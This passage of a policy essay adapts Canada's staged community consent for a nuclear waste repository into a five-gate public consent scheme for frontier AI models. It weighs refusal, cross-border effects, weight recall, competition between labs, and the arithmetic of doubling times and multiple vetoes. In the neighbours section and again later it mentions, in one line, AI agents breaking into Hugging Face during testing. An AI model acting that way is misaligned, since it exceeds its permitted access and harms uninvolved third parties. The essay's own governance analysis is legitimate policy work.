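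The five gates would avoid this if a refusal could be permanent. The first two gates come before the more capable model exists, so refusing at either would prevent the danger. No Canadian community could do that by refusing used fuel. Even after training, a developer can delete the model's weights, which is not possible with plutonium. Some developers accept the general idea of not building certain abilities. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI wrote on 30 November that there were reasons to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

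Declining also has a downside. Amodei wrote in September that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to speed up medicine. An assembly that considered only the dangers would overlook people who may die before a cure arrives. The assembly should hear from patients as well as security experts, and be able to approve a narrower medical system while refusing a general one. This difference between waste and AI is therefore more a reason to change the Canadian model, by allowing a final refusal, than to abandon it.

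### Finding the neighbours of an AI model

A repository has a fixed location, so people can argue about who lives near it or downstream. An AI model's effects aren't concentrated around one place. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, they harmed a company that had no part in it, and the town next to the data centre was no more exposed than any other. A developer could also move its training to a country that doesn't require staged consent, taking the jobs and tax revenue with it.

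National consent would address part of this. Most people whom a model could affect live in a country with a legislature, and a government can require models from anywhere to pass its release gates before companies sell them there. The European Union already has the power to order a dangerous model off its market. Training is harder for a government to control when it happens abroad, but the largest runs need big data centres and many specialized chips, which limits where they can take place.

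National consent would still leave out most of the people at risk. Approval by an American assembly would expose people in Kenya or Brazil to that risk without giving them a vote. Canada's search had this problem on a smaller scale, and Eagle Lake First Nation is in court over it. If the designers of an AI scheme fixed the list of participating countries, and the rule for adding others, before the first application, they could avoid some of the suspicion that the NWMO's choice of hosts attracted. But however the assembly was chosen, a small group of countries would still be deciding for everyone else.

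### Retrieving fuel and recalling a model

Crews could retrieve used fuel from the repository for generations, though at growing cost. But anyone can copy published model weights within minutes, and no order can recover every copy. Theft can have the same effect without anyone's consent.

The best reply is that publishing the weights is only one way to release a model. If a developer keeps the weights and lets customers use the model over the internet, it can cut off access later. The fifth gate should therefore require separate consent for publication, beyond consent for general use. Canada's rules are a useful precedent because they require the widest agreement for the step that is hardest to reverse. Crews may seal the repository's access tunnels and shafts only when the community, the NWMO and the regulators all agree.

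Publishing a model's weights also lets outside researchers study them in ways that a company might not allow, and users don't have to depend on one supplier. For a weak model, these benefits may well outweigh the risk. The case for a separate vote is strong only above the threshold, where one mistake could do great harm and nobody could undo it.

Theft is harder to deal with. It becomes possible as soon as training ends, three gates before general release, so the scheme requires evidence about security before training begins. Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers (distillation). By the time a developer withdraws access, someone else may have used it to help build a similar model. Keeping the weights private is therefore more likely to slow the spread of an ability than to prevent it.

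### Replacing whoever refuses

The NWMO could easily accept Nipigon's withdrawal because it had other communities to study. A national regulator or assembly deciding on AI has no substitute. Its refusal would be more like Saugeen Ojibway Nation's in 2020, which ended a project, and governments would be under pressure to take away its power to refuse.

A US law from the early 1980s gave states a veto over a nuclear waste repository within their borders but let Congress override it, which Western Confluence's *Principles for siting a nuclear waste repository* calls "an arguably fatal flaw". Congress used the override against Nevada in 2002 to approve the Yucca Mountain site. Canada's proposed national-interest listing could similarly weaken the federal cabinet's own power to refuse the repository.

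One reply is that AI has plenty of substitutes, but they are models rather than communities. The NWMO looked for a community that would accept much the same repository, whereas AI developers could bring different models to the same public. An assembly might reject a system that is good at cyberattacks and accept one with similar scientific abilities and fewer dangerous ones. A refusal would then block one developer's product while others could still apply, which should make the refusal easier for a government to accept.

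This works only if there are real alternatives. If every leading model gains the same dangerous ability at about the same size, rejecting them one by one amounts to a general halt. Developers could also keep reapplying with small changes until an assembly gave in. Limiting each model to one revised application a year would reduce that pressure.

### Waiting while rivals continue

The NWMO has no competitors, so when it waited for a community to decide, no other organization could bury Canada's fuel first. An AI developer that waits can lose customers and staff to a rival that may be less careful. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, but if both go ahead, both end up worse off than if they had held back.

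A single six-month gate could use up an American developer's lead over its domestic rivals, and perhaps over its Chinese ones. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wrote in his November essay that the leading US developers are usually within a few months of each other and seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. While Anthropic was delaying its next training run, Google released four models between mid-October and 18 November.

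Within one country, a law can deal with most of this by applying the same gates to every developer. A developer has much less to lose by waiting if it knows its rivals must wait too. Alaga and Schuett's plan follows the same logic, since one developer's failed test leads the others to pause. A law would be more dependable than a voluntary agreement because companies would be legally bound to comply. Embedded evaluators could check whether each company had paused.

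The reply is much weaker between countries. President Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down, and Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) considers a new international institution unlikely if members would have to share data and might lose a competitive advantage. The Institute for Progress recommends starting smaller, with the United States using its talks with China to draft joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. Until something like that exists, a country with gates would lose some of its lead while it made each decision. If it were six months ahead, it could choose to take two months over a decision, but not 14 years.

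Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, suggested that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If he is right, only the two release gates would be practical. They would still protect the public from much misuse but would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during testing.

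### Illustration: speed

The evaluation group METR measures a model's task horizon, which is the length of task that the model can complete half the time. It expresses that length as the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic cited these measurements in a June 2026 paper, which Fudan University summarized. Suppose that horizons double every four months, close to Anthropic's own estimate. The growth over any period is then:

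growth = 2^(months elapsed ÷ 4)

Six months is one and a half doublings, so horizons grow about 2.8-fold. If a model could manage one-hour tasks when a gate closed and the rest of the field kept going, its successors could manage tasks of nearly three hours when the gate opened. Five six-month gates would take 30 months, and horizons would grow about 180-fold in that time. Canada's search took 14 years, which is 42 doublings.

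The result depends on the doubling time, which Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* gives as seven months for software development abilities and five for cybersecurity.

| Doubling time | Growth during a three-month wait | Growth during a six-month gate | Doublings in 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 42 |
| Five months | 1.5 times | 2.3 times | About 34 |
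| Seven months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 24 |

At any of these speeds, a process as long as Canada's would be useless for deciding about a particular model. But these numbers are not forecasts. The trend can't meaningfully continue for forty-two doublings, which would turn a one-hour task into one that takes a person about 500 million years. Longer tasks are also not necessarily more dangerous. And the calculation assumes that development continues outside the consent process. If every leading developer had to wait, the doubling time would lengthen, which is what supporters of pacing want.

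Canada's 14 years also overstate how long consent takes, because much of that time went to surveys, drilling, and narrowing 22 candidate sites down to one. Still, as another article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes, winning a community's approval for a repository can take decades. This is partly because trust takes time to build. An assembly could learn the subject in a few months but might take longer to trust the developers or the regulator.

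The assembly could save time by doing most of its work before a developer applies. It could set the conditions a model must meet at the next threshold, then take a few weeks to check whether a particular model meets them. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* supports part of this idea, arguing that democratic governance should concentrate on the parts of AI development that still allow time for deliberation, and on outcomes more than technical details. The risk is that setting conditions in advance becomes approval in principle, which people at the Seaborn hearings feared and which national-interest listing would give the repository. To limit that risk, the assembly would have to keep its final vote and be free to reject a model that met every condition.

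### Illustration: the number of vetoes

One argument against giving every affected nation a veto over the repository is that each added veto makes approval less likely, and this applies to AI too. If each party independently has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is 81 per cent with two parties but only 12 per cent with twenty.

Adding stages lowers the chance of approval, just as adding parties does. In the five-gate scheme the regulator decides five times and the assembly twice, making seven decisions. The chance that a model passes them all is 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent. If twenty parties each had a veto at all five gates, there would be 100 decisions and the chance would fall to about one in 38,000.

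Allowing a second attempt would also greatly improve a developer's chances. If the developer could revise its application once after each refusal, and the revised version again had a 0.9 chance of approval, each decision would go in its favour 99 per cent of the time. The chance of passing all seven would rise to about 93 per cent, and the chance of twenty parties all agreeing at a single gate would rise from 12 to 82 per cent.

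The 0.9 figure is invented, and real decisions are not independent. A regulator that has approved a training run will probably be more inclined to approve what follows, partly because refusing would waste the money already spent. The assembly would also hear much of the same evidence as the regulator. Both effects would make approval at every stage more likely.

The calculation also treats safe and dangerous models alike, although the gates are meant to tell them apart. Suppose each decision approves a safe model 95 per cent of the time and a dangerous one 60 per cent of the time. About 70 per cent of safe models would then pass all seven decisions, compared with 3 per cent of dangerous ones. Several moderately good checks can therefore distinguish safe models from dangerous ones as well as one very good check, provided their errors are independent. If all seven decisions relied on the same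 flawed test, a dangerous model that passed once would pass every time, and about 60 per cent of dangerous models would get through. The regulator and the assembly would therefore each need money to commission their own tests, just as Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation would need it to check the NWMO's studies.
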